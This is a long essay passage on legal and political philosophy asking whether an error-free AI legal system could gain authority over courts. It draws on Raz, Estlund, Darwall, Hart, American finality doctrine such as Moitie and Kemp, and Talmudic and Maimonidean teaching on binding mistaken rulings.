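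Preemption, which the previous section discussed for beliefs, applies here to the reasons people act on. Hershovitz gives the example of a baseball commissioner who supports the Milwaukee Brewers. He can cheer for them and think about them as much as he likes, but he must not let that affect his official decisions. Similarly, a tenant under a binding order can still think she owes nothing, but she must not act on that thought. Raz allowed that a clearly mistaken directive may fail to bind, though this exception would never apply to an error-free system.

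The last part, the independence condition, limits authority to matters where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. A government might choose people's careers or friends better than they do, but Raz thought it would have no right to. Most people, though, would be glad for someone else to work out whether an email is "in writing".

### What the service conception leaves open

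The normal justification thesis compares an authority with the subject's own judgment, not with a rival authority. Suppose the tenant would answer legal questions correctly 60% of the time on her own, 80% of the time by following the court and 95% of the time by following the system. Both the court and the system pass the test, and the thesis does not determine which should prevail.

The system could still weaken the court's claim to authority. If the tenant can consult it for free and judge correctly 95% of the time with its help, she would do worse by following a court that is right 80% of the time. The court would then seem to lose its authority over anyone with access to the system, even though the system has no power to order anything. A defender of the court can reply that people also have reason to end their disputes peacefully and on terms that bind both sides. That does not happen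 if the tenant and her landlord each act on their own reading of the law, even if hers is correct.

Raz's test also concerns reasons in general, while the system is an expert only on law. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help capture people who had escaped slavery. An error-free system would have reported that duty accurately, and anyone who obeyed would have acted worse than someone who refused. Knowing the law therefore helps people comply with their reasons only if they have reason to obey that law. It is easy to accept that they have reason to obey a rule about notice, but this condition means that the system could never have more authority than the laws it applies.

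People must also be able to tell that an authority serves them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which considers whether a superintelligent machine could have a limited role in government, reads Raz as restricting his thesis to cases where subjects can evaluate the authority's performance. They may be unable to do so if the machine is far more capable than they are. This is less of a problem for legal answers that people can check, such as whether an obscure provision exists, than for judgments about whether someone took reasonable care.

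### Experts and bosses

If the tenant lived next door to a retired tax inspector who had never made a mistake about anyone's taxes, she would be wise to ask him what she owed, but he would have no right to bill her for the tax.

The political philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter quotes Estlund's challenge from *Democratic Authority* (2008): "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund grants that some people make better political decisions than others, but he denies that this alone settles who should rule.

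Estlund defended the point in a 2006 exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on the website Cato Unbound. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy*, he considers giving more power to economists or college graduates. He claims only that some citizens could reasonably doubt that these groups would rule well, not that they would rule badly. He thinks those doubts are enough to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept the experts' decisions as binding.

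Caplan objected that a majority also bosses people around. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses*, but replied that although some bosses are legitimate, "because I know best" does not make them so. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, Caplan answered that knowing best seems a much more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's standard comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Under that standard, expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable, though not necessarily to people with crazy views, so the outcome depends on whose doubts count.

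Citizens might doubt the system for different reasons. It has no social class or property, but the company that built it may own property, and its biggest customer might be a landlords' association. Public tests of the kind Volokh and Hasday propose could remove some of these doubts. If they removed every reasonable doubt, this part of Estlund's objection would no longer apply. The logical point would remain, because the tax inspector has no power over the tenant even if nobody doubts him. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, the philosopher Daniel Viehoff also rejects rule by experts without questioning their expertise.

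Peter doubts that there is sufficiently robust expertise on the complex issues that political decisions often concern. This is a strong reason not to let a machine set tax rates, but a weaker reason not to let one decide whether an email counts as notice, if that question has a determinate answer, because the argument for trusting the machine assumes that it has the expertise.

Raz has an answer to Estlund, since his test for authority requires more than knowledge. People must act better if they treat someone's directives as binding, and the matter must not be one they should decide for themselves. An expert whom people obey badly, or who gives orders about their friendships, fails the test. But the tax inspector may pass it. If the tenant would pay her taxes more correctly by treating his directives as binding, he seems to have authority over her tax return under Raz's theory.

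Anyone who justifies courts only by the quality of their rulings has a problem once a machine produces better ones, because the same reasoning could then support letting the machine decide. *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* (Slater 2025) finds a similar problem in an argument for replacing ordinary parliaments with legislatures that each handle a single issue. It concludes that if the argument worked, it could also support decisions by advanced AI.

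### Who may demand obedience

A saver might retire richer if she treated her financial adviser's recommendations as orders. If she ignores one, she may be foolish, but the adviser cannot reprimand her for disobedience. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) argues that Raz's normal justification thesis misses this difference between good advice and authority, and gives "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. The benefits of treating someone as an authority do not make him one, just as the benefits of feeling confident before an exam are not evidence that a student will pass.

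Darwall agrees that an authority's directives give people reasons that exclude other reasons. But he connects this to accountability, meaning the authority can demand obedience and hold people responsible if they refuse. On this view, the tenant could have excellent reasons to follow the system every time and still not be answerable to it.

McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, reconstructs Raz's 2010 reply to Darwall and finds that it seems to depend on two principles about knowledge or justified belief. A follower of Raz can also say that the financial adviser fails the independence condition, because people may reasonably prefer to manage their own savings even if they do it worse. That answer helps Raz with the adviser but does little to exclude the system, because the tenant's rent is also the landlord's concern.

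Another Razian reply is that people are often already accountable for the duties an authority identifies. If the tenant owes rent, her landlord can demand it no matter who told her she owes it. A directive that correctly states her debt therefore concerns something she must already answer for. This is right, but she answers to the landlord, not to the system. Similarly, the tax inspector can be just as accurate about what she owes in taxes, but the right to collect them still belongs to the tax office.

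Hershovitz generalizes the point in a later essay, *The Role of Authority*, arguing that being able to play a role doesn't by itself establish authority. A spectator with perfect eyesight might make a better referee than the one on the pitch, but something has to make him the referee. A defender of premise 5 who replies that the league should appoint him concedes that he needs an appointment.

### When the procedure matters as well as the result

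Hershovitz's earlier article makes the different criticism that the normal justification thesis judges directives only by their content. The thesis therefore cannot explain why people object when a government makes important decisions behind closed doors, even if the decisions are good. Hershovitz accepts that only results matter with a doctor or a guitar teacher. A patient has no reason to care whether his doctor read the research herself or phoned a specialist, so long as the treatment is the best available.

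He gives several reasons to care about how decisions are made. Letting people take part in government allows them to help shape the rules they live under. It also treats them as equals, which matters because it is hard to identify experts on moral questions. It may be a fair way to distribute power, and people with no say can become alienated even when others decide well for them. He concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right."

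A defender of Raz would obviously reply that these values are among people's reasons. If people have reason to respect the result of a fair vote, then obeying that result helps them comply with their reasons, which satisfies the normal justification thesis. Hershovitz objects that this would make the thesis empty, because it could accommodate any true theory of legitimacy. He also points out that the thesis concerns reasons that bear on the matter being decided. A directive about prescription drugs meets this test if it helps people make better decisions about drugs, however the authority arrived at it.

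Raz partly shared Hershovitz's view. He thought the value of participation could justify accepting some shortfall in performance, though he held that democracy's legitimacy depends on its ability to deliver sound decisions. Hershovitz would accept a larger shortfall, so they disagree partly about how much accuracy to give up. But Hershovitz admits that a fair procedure with consistently disastrous results might undermine the values that made it worth having, and that people also want experts to make some decisions.

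Hershovitz is mostly concerned with making laws, while the system answers questions about laws that already exist. If a legislature has clearly decided that email counts as writing, a court that rules otherwise frustrates a democratic decision, so people who value self-government have reason to want the accurate answer. But whoever answers an open question makes a new rule. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the judges and the system disagreed on 220, and the judges were wrong on 70 of them. Respect for democratic decisions is a reason to prefer the system's answer in those 70 cases, but not in the other 150.

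A similar limit applies to Sean Donahue's argument in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*. Donahue thinks that common objections to epistocracy, or rule by those who know best, may not apply to rule by AI, but that rule by AI would still deny peoples the chance of collective moral achievement. A country that abolishes slavery after decades of campaigning can be proud of it, and would deserve less credit if a machine had ordered it. People would lose little of this kind of achievement if a machine applied a settled rule about notice periods, but they might lose more if it decided an open question about what a constitution's guarantee of equality requires.

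### Where else authority could come from

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that people who discuss automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance or qualities such as accuracy, expertise and efficiency. It also finds that the main philosophical theories of state legitimacy, including consent and democratic authorization, are poorly suited to showing when automated decisions are legitimate. Those theories are more helpful for a system that does a court's job, because people already use them to explain why courts have power.

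The tenant and landlord could agree in the lease to let the system settle their disputes. Its answer would then bind them much as an arbitrator's decision does. Its accuracy would be a good reason to choose it, but its authority to bind them would come from their agreement. If they had chosen a less accurate arbitrator, that arbitrator's decision would bind them rather than the system's.

Consent works less well as a basis for the authority of a whole state. Hershovitz notes that few people do anything that could reasonably count as consenting to the nearly limitless authority that governments claim. He also agrees with Raz that consent is not enough if the authority is unacceptable for other reasons, since consenting to obey a wicked ruler is like promising to do something atrocious. Consent to a hopelessly inaccurate arbitrator might fail for a similar reason.

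Estlund suggests that people can sometimes be bound as if they had consented, when it would have been wrong to refuse. Accuracy matters more on this view than it would if actual consent were required. Suppose the landlord rejects the system only because he expects the court to make a mistake in his favour. His refusal looks wrong, and it looks worse the more accurate the system is. But a landlord who prefers a public court because he can question a judge there has a respectable reason, and it is hard to say that he has wronged his tenant.

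**Fair procedure.** In *On Estlund's democratic authority*, Enoch explains that Estlund calls a state legitimate if it may issue and enforce its commands "owing to the process by which they were produced". A system could follow a fair process in which it hears both sides, gives them equal time and treats like cases alike. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* adds Thomas Christiano's requirement that institutions treat people as equals in ways those people can recognize. To meet it, the system would have to let the tenant see that her arguments received the same treatment as the landlord's.

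Accuracy is part of what makes a legal procedure fair. A coin toss gives both sides an equal chance, but a tenant who has already paid her rent would rightly object to having her case decided that way. Estlund similarly argues that democracy must do better than random choice to have authority. But a more accurate procedure is not always fairer. A system that secretly read the landlord's private messages might establish what the parties had agreed more often than a court could, but he would still have grounds to complain.

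Some critics think a procedure fails if people cannot understand it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary when a system cannot justify them in a way people understand. This is mainly a claim about perceived legitimacy, though people may be right to object. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that governing power must be widely knowable and open to challenge, and that opaque computer systems could make this impossible. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues more cautiously that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations towards the public. On that view, an opaque machine judge is illegitimate if the parties have a right to reasons and do not get them.

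**Democratic enactment.** A legislature could pass a statute that gives the machine's answers the force of law. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which applies Raz's ideas to generative AI, holds that legal authority always depends on a norm of a particular legal system that confers it. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that statistical accuracy does not make answers binding without a transfer of authority. The statute would make that transfer. Lawmakers might choose the machine for its accuracy, but the answers of a less accurate one would also be binding if they chose it instead.

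This also shows how a court can have the power to decide without having the better answer. In the tenant's country, the constitution or a statute gives courts that power, so an error-free system's full description of the law would have to include it. If asked about the dispute, the system would answer that the email was valid notice and that the court may settle the matter.

A democratic grant of power should also be revocable. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorization among relative equals. It warns that if people regarded a machine as superintelligent, the authorization would become unconditional, because nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgment. The concern is reasonable, but the result isn't inevitable. A client can dismiss a lawyer whom she could never beat in an argument, and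 a legislature could repeal the system's powers without showing that any of its answers was wrong. The legislature would need to take care over who interprets the repealing statute, though, because if the system did, it would be deciding the limits of its own power.

**Coordination.** Sometimes it matters more that people follow the same rule than which rule they follow. Hershovitz uses Raz's example of driving, where it hardly matters whether everyone keeps left or right. An authority that can get people to follow one rule helps them all, even if it knows no more about roads than they do, because there is no correct answer to find before it chooses.

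Legal disputes need coordination too. Suppose the court and the system disagree on 23% of questions, as in the earlier example, and half the population follows each. A landlord and tenant drawn at random would follow different sources half the time, so in 1,000 disputes they would hold contradictory answers in about 115. If everyone followed the same source, there would be no such conflicts, but the court would be wrong 200 times and the system only 50.

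A system could therefore coordinate people at least as well as a court, and its accuracy is a reason to choose it. But one person can't make that choice alone. As long as bailiffs, banks and land registries follow the court, a tenant who follows the system's better answer can't get them to act on it.

### How accurate an authority has to be

Accuracy matters on all these accounts, though none of them makes it sufficient for a right to decide. An arbitrator who decides at random does not do what the parties agreed to. An otherwise fair procedure that regularly holds innocent people liable is unfair to them. A legislature that assigns disputes to a court expects the court to apply its statutes. An authority can therefore lose its claim to decide by being wrong too often, even though that claim rested on something other than accuracy.

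It is hard to say how accurate an authority must be. Estlund's comparison with random choice would set the minimum very low, and the federal judges who followed the law in 52% of the car accident cases would barely meet it. The minimum might also rise as better methods appear. A hospital that diagnosed broken bones by touch did nothing wrong in 1850, but today it would have to explain why it had no X-ray machine. Similarly, a court that is right 80% of the time may be acceptable until a method that is right 95% of the time is available.

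Even so, a court cannot lose its authority as soon as something more accurate exists. AI developers release new models every few months, and each could be more accurate than the last. If authority passed automatically to the most accurate model, people would have to settle which one that was before they knew whose answer was binding, and they would disagree about that too.

A weaker version of premise 5 avoids this problem. On this version, if one source is more accurate than another, those who assign the power to decide have a reason to give it to the more accurate source, and the reason grows stronger as the gap widens. In the example of the 1,000 disputes, leaving the decisions with the court means 150 fewer correct answers. A legislature might accept that loss for the sake of public hearings, or because it doesn't trust the company that runs the system, but it should be able to explain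 why. The tenant can demand that explanation from her representatives, though the bailiff still takes his orders from the court in the meantime.

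## Why a mistaken ruling still binds

The tenant can no longer appeal, so the judgment against her is final and she has to pay even if the court misread the statute. Judges know that courts make such mistakes, and they deliberately leave many uncorrected. A more accurate machine would remove only some of their reasons for doing so.

### How a case comes to an end

A party who thinks a judge got the law wrong can usually appeal to a higher court. Once the last court has ruled, or the time for appealing has run out, the loser cannot start again with a new lawsuit. American lawyers call this claim preclusion, or res judicata. Open Casebook's *Former Adjudication* explains that it applies if the first judgment was valid, final and on the merits, and the second case involves the same claim between the same parties. It also covers arguments the loser could have made but didn't, so someone ordered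 to pay a promissory note cannot come back later with proof that the note was forged.

The rule holds even after a higher court has exposed the mistake. In the 1970s, shoppers in northern California sued several department store owners for fixing the price of women's clothing. A federal court dismissed all the suits because the shoppers had not suffered an injury that antitrust law covers. The plaintiffs in five suits appealed. Two others, Moitie and Brown, filed new suits in state court instead. The US Supreme Court then held in another case that retail buyers can suffer such an injury, and the five suits on appeal were revived. An appeals court let Moitie and Brown proceed too, citing "simple justice". In 1981 the Supreme Court reversed that decision, because a final judgment binds the parties even if it was wrong or rested on a principle that a court later overruled.

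Moitie and Brown had chosen not to appeal, which makes the result easier to accept. It is harder to accept in *Reed v. Allen* (1932), where two people claimed the same property under a will. One of them lost two lawsuits over it and appealed only the first. He won that appeal and was entitled to the rents already collected, but his rival kept the property under the second judgment. Justice Cardozo dissented, arguing that a system of procedure is perverted when it "multiplies impediments to justice without the warrant of clear necessity".

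Williams and Hurney's *Kemp v. United States* (2022) describes exceptions under the American federal rule, which lets a court reopen a final judgment because of a mistake, new evidence, fraud, a void judgment or any other reason that justifies relief. A party who relies on mistake, new evidence or fraud has to ask within a year. The paper discusses the 2022 case of the same name, in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that "mistake" includes a judge's error of law.

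That defeated Dexter Kemp, the prisoner who brought the case, though it sounds helpful to anyone who lost because a judge misread a statute. A court had dismissed his challenge to his sentence as too late, and he did not appeal. Three years later, he asked the court to reopen the matter. Midpage's *Kemp v. United States* reports that the appeals court agreed his original challenge had been on time. But the dismissal stood because the error counted as a "mistake", which he had only a year to point out.

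Prisoners can also challenge a final judgment through habeas corpus, in which a court examines whether a person's detention is lawful. *Preclusion and Criminal Judgment* notes that this is in tension with the ordinary rules against reopening a case.

### The scorer and the score

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart defended the distinction between a final court and an infallible one by comparing courts to the scorer in a game. The distinction may seem pedantic if calling a supreme court's ruling wrong changes nobody's rights.

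Players in cricket can keep score themselves, and they usually agree on the score. If they appoint an official scorer whose rulings are final, their own counts no longer affect the result. But the scoring rule is the same as before, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though he made a mistake.

Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", in which the only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. That scorer could never be wrong, and players who announced a score could only be predicting his decision. In cricket, a player who insists that the batsman never moved is applying the same rule as the scorer, but only the scorer's answer is binding. The system is in the player's position as long as nobody has given it the authority to decide cases. Its answer that the tenant owes nothing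 can be legally correct and still have no effect on the judgment.

Hart thought that if the scorer often makes mistakes, or stops trying to apply the scoring rule, the players must eventually either reject his rulings or end up playing the game of "scorer's discretion". Courts could change a legal system in the same way by ignoring even the clearest statutes.

Some philosophers think Hart's position is contradictory. In *Another way to meet Hart's challenge*, Kristan (2018) objects that if incorrect rulings bind, it becomes legally correct to comply with what is legally incorrect. He proposes that final decisions are not legally fallible. On this view, critics of a ruling would be challenging the court's claim to agree with the legal sources, without proving a legal error.

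The contradiction disappears if we separate the question of whether the tenant's email was valid notice from the question of what she must do now that a court has ruled. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) similarly separates two things a judge does at once in declaring someone guilty. The judge ends the dispute between the parties and gives that person the legal status of a guilty person, which lasts until a court sets the verdict aside. The judge also asserts that the verdict is right in law, and that assertion can be false. Even on Kristan's view, the system could show that the ruling against the tenant does not match the statute, so the tenant could keep most of her complaint, though she could not call the ruling an "error".

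In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson denied that the Court is final because it is infallible and wrote that it is infallible only because it is final. The case concerned four Black prisoners sentenced to death in North Carolina, who claimed, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Brown v. Allen*, that racism had tainted the selection of their juries. Jackson observed that whenever one court reviews another's decisions, it reverses some of them. He attributed this to judges' differing outlooks and denied that it proves the higher court does better justice. He thought a "super-Supreme Court" would reverse many of the Supreme Court's own reversals.

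Jackson was hardly claiming that his court made no mistakes, since he had just said that another court would often disagree with it. Only a literal reading of his remark contradicts Hart, who denied that finality makes anyone infallible. A court that expects such disagreement does not base its power on always being right. Proof that a machine makes fewer mistakes therefore does not refute the court's claim to decide, just as a slow-motion replay does not give spectators the authority to keep score.

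The replay is still a good reason to change how the game is run. Scorers and courts both have a duty to apply the rules as well as they can. If a court regularly misreads statutes that a machine reads correctly, it should not refuse the machine's help just because its own rulings are final.

### A statute that makes the system the final court

Suppose a statute provides that, from 1 January, the system decides every appeal on a question of lease law, and its decisions are final. On 31 December the system answers that a tenant's email was valid notice, and bailiffs can ignore that answer. When it gives the same answer in her neighbour's appeal on 2 January, every bailiff must follow it. The system was just as accurate in December, so its authority comes from the statute, and its accuracy is only the legislators' reason for passing it.

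If a fault makes the system misread one lease, its ruling still binds, because the statute makes all its rulings final. If the statute instead made only correct rulings binding, any loser could claim that the ruling against her was incorrect, and whoever decided that claim would be the real final court. Appeals have to stop somewhere, and Hart pointed out that no set of rules can provide a remedy for every breach, including a breach by the last authority.

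The wording of the statute also matters. It could require the system to apply the existing law of leases, or it could define the law of leases as whatever the system answers. The second version is scorer's discretion. The system could not make a mistake under it, but only because there would be no independent law to get wrong, so a perfect record would be worthless. Anyone who wants the system for its accuracy should insist on the first version.

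### If everyone can see that the ruling is wrong

Now suppose there is no such statute, but everyone can consult, for free, a system they all know is error-free. A court has made its final ruling against the tenant. The statute at issue clearly counts email as writing, so this is not a case of open texture. The tenant, the landlord, the judge and the bailiff can all see that the ruling is wrong.

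**The loser.** The tenant still has a legal duty to pay, as Moitie and Brown were still bound after the Supreme Court had rejected the view of the law on which they lost. One common reason for obeying courts is weaker here, though. Usually a judgment settles a disagreement between two people who each believe they are right, and in this case the landlord knows that he is not. The judgment entitles him to collect the money without obliging him to, so he could tell the bailiff to stop. If he insists, she must pay, though she can fairly say that he is exploiting a mistake. (The Talmud has its own rule for a person who knows that the court has erred.)

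A bailiff should probably still enforce a mistaken court order. If bailiffs could refuse whenever the system disagreed with the court, the power to decide cases would pass to them without any legislature choosing this. They would also use it poorly, because a bailiff usually has the order but not the case file, and the system's answer depends on the facts it is given. The bailiff can report the mistake to someone with the power to correct it.

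A jailer may be in a different position. Suppose a statute limits a sentence to five years and a court has imposed ten. From the start of the sixth year, the jailer is holding someone who should be free. Unlike rent, that time can't be given back. The jailer has a much stronger moral reason to refuse than the bailiff, and the prisoner has a much stronger claim to have a court reconsider the sentence. Jackson wanted to restrict habeas corpus severely, yet he accepted that society has no interest in maintaining an unconstitutional conviction.

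**Later courts.** If the tenant sues the landlord to get her money back, the next court must treat the matter as settled, even if that court has consulted the system. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in an older case that a judgment would be "but an idle ceremony" if a later court could re-examine the reasons for it and substitute its own.

Another tenant who gives notice by email is not bound by that judgment, because she was not a party to it. But the ruling may also be a precedent, and if it came from the country's highest court, lower courts may have to follow it. Courts differ in this from scorers, whose mistakes do not become rules for the next match. An error-free system would then have to change its answer. Email counted as writing before the ruling, but afterwards the correct advice to a new tenant might be that it does not, until the highest court overrules itself or the legislature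 changes the law.

So a mistaken precedent can do far more harm than the judgment that created it. The precedent is also easier to correct, because a court can restore the right reading for future leases without making this landlord return the money. The Supreme Court did something similar with the department stores when it corrected the law for other shoppers but left the judgments against Moitie and Brown in place.

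Public access would also change how a judge's wrong ruling should be understood. A judge who misreads a statute today is usually doing her best to apply it. If she consulted a system she knew to be error-free and then ruled the other way on a determinate question, she would no longer be trying to apply the law. A few such rulings would be misconduct, but if most judges ruled this way and people accepted it, the country would have moved towards scorer's discretion.

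### Settled error against endless reopening

Letting a mistaken ruling stand can have terrible results. In a case decided together with Brown's, North Carolina had sentenced two prisoners, both 17 when arrested, to death for a murder. Their lawyers served the appeal papers one day late, so the state's supreme court refused to hear the appeal, and the US Supreme Court held that the missed deadline also ruled out federal review. Justice Hugo Black protested in dissent that Black people made up about 47% of the county's population, yet none had served on a grand jury there in modern times.

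Jackson was more worried about the burden of reopening cases. Prisoners filed 127 federal habeas petitions against state convictions in 1941 and 541 in 1952, and only 1.8% of the 1952 petitioners, about ten people, succeeded. He feared that good claims would get lost among the bad ones, since someone who has to search a haystack tends to conclude that "the needle is not worth the search". Reading more than fifty petitions to find one good claim seems worthwhile when the claim may save a life, but few people would do it for a dispute over a year's rent.

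Reopening a ruling also has little value if the second court is no better than the first. Suppose a court decided 1,000 yes-or-no questions that each have a right answer, and got 800 right. A second court then decides them all again, with independent errors, and its answers replace the old ones.

| Who decides again | Mistakes corrected | Correct rulings replaced by mistakes | Correct at the end |
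|---|---|---|---|
| A court that is right 80% of the time | 160 | 160 | 800 |
| A system that is right 95% of the time | 190 | 40 | 950 |
| An error-free system | 200 | 0 | 1,000 |

The second court reverses 320 rulings but leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, which is Jackson's point about reversals. A third court of the same quality would reverse another 320. With fallible judges, it makes sense to stop somewhere, even if the stopping point is arbitrary. An error-free system would reverse only the 200 mistakes, and asking it again would change nothing, so no rule is needed to end the process.

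Two of the best arguments for finality are that reopening cases is expensive and that it may make things worse. A cheap, error-free check would therefore remove both. In *Kemp*, for example, a machine could have recalculated the deadline for the judges in seconds.

It would not remove the other reasons for letting a mistaken ruling stand. People rely on judgments. If a court wrongly awarded a house to one of two heirs twenty years ago, the winner may have sold it to a family who knew nothing about the dispute. Correcting the mistake now would take their home, and this harm grows with time, however easy the check is. The system also cannot improve on a ruling that chose between two permissible answers to an open question. And it answers only questions of law, while Jackson complained that the petitions almost always asked the Court to take a different view of the facts, so it would not have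 resolved most of them. Someone would still have to make a final decision about which facts to give the system.

The best time for the check is before a judgment becomes final, when nobody has yet relied on it. The tenant could ask for it during the appeal period, and the court could correct its reading of "in writing" before the landlord had spent the rent. Older judgments need more caution, except where the mistake is still doing serious harm. A prisoner in the sixth year of a sentence that the law limits to five suffers more each day the court refuses to review it, and nobody has a legitimate interest in relying on his imprisonment.

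## How Jewish and Islamic law answer the question

When a secular court misreads a statute, someone may lose money or freedom. In religious law, a mistaken ruling can also lead a believer to disobey God, so it is harder to accept that the ruling should stand. Religious lawyers must also consider an error-free source, since God presumably knows what God's law requires. Long before computers, rabbis discussed what to do if heaven gave one answer and most scholars gave another.

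### The Oven of Akhnai

Their best-known discussion is a story in the Babylonian Talmud (Bava Metzia 59b), the main collection of rabbinic law and debate. Someone had cut an earthenware oven into segments and put sand between them. Rabbi Eliezer held that the segments did not make a complete vessel, so the oven could not become ritually impure. The other rabbis held that it could, because it still worked as an oven. Hart would probably have put this oven at the fringe of the word "vessel".

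In Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai*, a translation of the story, Eliezer tries every argument he has and convinces nobody. He then says that a carob tree will prove him right, and the tree moves a hundred cubits, roughly 50 metres. The rabbis answer that a carob tree proves nothing about law. They still disagree with him after a stream flows backwards and the walls of the study hall start to fall. A voice from heaven then asks why they are arguing with Eliezer, when the law is always as he says. Rabbi Joshua replies by quoting Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah explains that God has already given the Torah, which requires people to follow the majority. According to the prophet Elijah, God smiled and said, "My children have triumphed over Me."

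Nobody in the story claims that the voice is fake or mistaken. The rabbis know that an error-free source disagrees with their ruling, but they uphold the ruling anyway, so they reject premise 5. They base this on the verse about majorities, which is itself divine law. The voice was like a system that correctly told the tenant her notice was valid but left out that a court had the power to decide.

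It is less clear whether the oven was really pure. Perhaps it was, and the majority's mistake was binding, as Hart thought a scorer's mistake could be. Or perhaps God had handed over the law so completely that the majority's vote made the oven impure, in which case there was no mistake for a more accurate machine to correct. The voice's statement that the law agrees with Eliezer fits the first reading better.

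The story is evidence against deferring to a source because of what it is. If rabbis can overrule the author of the law, they can surely overrule a computer that has only its text. But they are still free to consult a computer and be persuaded. The heavenly voice gave no reasons, whereas a computer that pointed out a forgotten passage would be more like Eliezer at the start of the day, when he was still arguing and his colleagues could change their minds.

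The story portrays the majority unfavorably. The rabbis burned everything Eliezer had declared pure and ostracized him. When he wept, a third of the world's olives, wheat and barley were damaged. A wave nearly drowned Rabban Gamaliel, the head of the sages, who protested that he had acted only "so that disputes will not proliferate in Israel". The sea calmed, but he died later, after Eliezer prayed. My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59* quotes the scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, who says that God accepts majority rule but not as an excuse for causing pain. The rabbis had the power to overrule Eliezer about the oven even though he was right, but they were not entitled to humiliate him.

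The story may also exaggerate how boldly rabbis behaved. Sefaria's *The Oven of Akhnai and the Anxiety of Rabbinic Authority* summarizes a 2006 article by Christine Hayes, who compared such claims about rabbinic power with actual cases. Early sources from the Land of Israel show rabbis using their authority boldly, even to overrule biblical law. Later rabbis in Babylonia avoided doing so and played down the earlier examples, yet their texts contain the grandest claims about rabbinic power. Hayes thinks these claims reflect anxiety more than confidence.

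Rabbi Joshua was later on the other side of a similar dispute. The rabbinic court used witnesses' reports of the new moon to set the start of each month, and therefore the dates of festivals. Gamaliel sometimes accepted testimony that his colleagues thought astronomically impossible. After one such ruling, Joshua calculated that the Day of Atonement fell on a different date. Gamaliel ordered him to appear on that date with his staff and money, which it is forbidden to carry on the Day of Atonement. Rabbi Akiva persuaded him to go, arguing that festivals fall when the court proclaims them, even if the court has the date wrong. When Joshua arrived, Gamaliel kissed him and called him his teacher in wisdom and his pupil in obedience.

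A computer can calculate the moon's position better than either man could. But if Akiva was right, the court's proclamation determined the date of the Day of Atonement, and an astronomer could correct the court about the moon without changing that date.

### Prophets, and judges who call right left

The medieval philosopher and jurist Maimonides based a rule about prophets on "It is not in heaven." In Fordham University's translation of his code, a prophet who claims God has told him how to settle a point of law is a false prophet and is to be put to death, even if he performs a sign. A note in *Yesodei haTorah Chapter 9*, an annotated edition, adds a later commentator's view that this applies even when the prophet's ruling is legally correct.

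In his *Commentary on the Mishnah* (1168), Maimonides imagined a thousand prophets as great as Elijah on one side of a legal question and 1,001 sages on the other, and held that the law follows the sages. This would be a bad rule if accuracy were the only aim, because one prophet who had truly heard the answer from God would outweigh any number of sages. Maimonides based the rule on Deuteronomy, which sends people with a hard case to "the judge" of their day and does not mention prophets.

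He trusted prophets who had been tested. His code requires people to test a new prophet many times by asking him to predict the future, and one small error disqualifies him. A prediction of disaster that fails does not count, because God may have relented. Once he has passed, they must stop testing him and obey him if he tells them to start a war or build a wall. They must obey even if he tells them to break a commandment temporarily, as Elijah did when he offered sacrifices outside Jerusalem. The only commandment he can never suspend is the ban on idolatry.

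So a prophet with a perfect record has binding authority over a war but none over the meaning of a law. This could be partly because accurate predictions are no evidence of legal skill. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Maimonides would reject the prophet's answer even if it came from God. Maimonides objected to using prophecy to settle law and wanted people to learn law from those who reason about it. A prophet who was also a scholar could argue and vote like any other scholar.

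A computer works from legal texts rather than revelation, so Maimonides' rule about prophets does not obviously exclude it. A system most resembles his prophet when it gives only an answer and supports it with its record of accuracy. If a system sets out an argument, scholars can examine it, even if, as Posner warned, that argument is not what produced the answer.

Rabbinic sources disagree about how far people must obey judges. Deuteronomy 17:11, which Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate* reproduces, tells people not to deviate from the judges' verdict "either to the right or to the left". The Sifrei, an early rabbinic commentary, takes this to mean that people must obey even if the judges seem to them to be calling right left and left right. The Jerusalem Talmud takes the same words to mean the opposite, that people must obey only when the judges call right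 right and left left.

One way to reconcile them relies on the word "seem". Most people who think a high court has confused right and left are mistaken, so the Sifrei's advice could be ordinary deference to experts. In that case, it would not apply to someone who knows the court is wrong.

### When a scholar knows that the court has erred

The Talmud's tractate Horayot, which concerns mistaken rulings, discusses people who know that a court is wrong. While the Temple stood, anyone who unknowingly broke certain commandments had to bring an offering. If the court wrongly permitted a kind of fat that the Torah forbids, a person who ate it because of the ruling owed no offering of his own, since he had relied on the court. But a judge on that court, or a student learned enough to rule, owed an offering if he ate the fat knowing that the ruling was wrong.

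The rabbis found this puzzling because the offering was for people who sinned by mistake, and this scholar knew the fat was forbidden. They concluded that his mistake was thinking he had a duty to follow the sages even when they were wrong.

This is hard to reconcile with the Sifrei, but the practical conflict is smaller than it looks. The court had only permitted the fat, so the scholar could decline to eat it without disobeying. He would face a conflict if the court ordered him to do something forbidden. In the thirteenth century, Nahmanides proposed that a scholar who disagrees with a permissive ruling should not rely on it, but must put his arguments to the court. If the majority hears and rejects them, he has to accept its decision.

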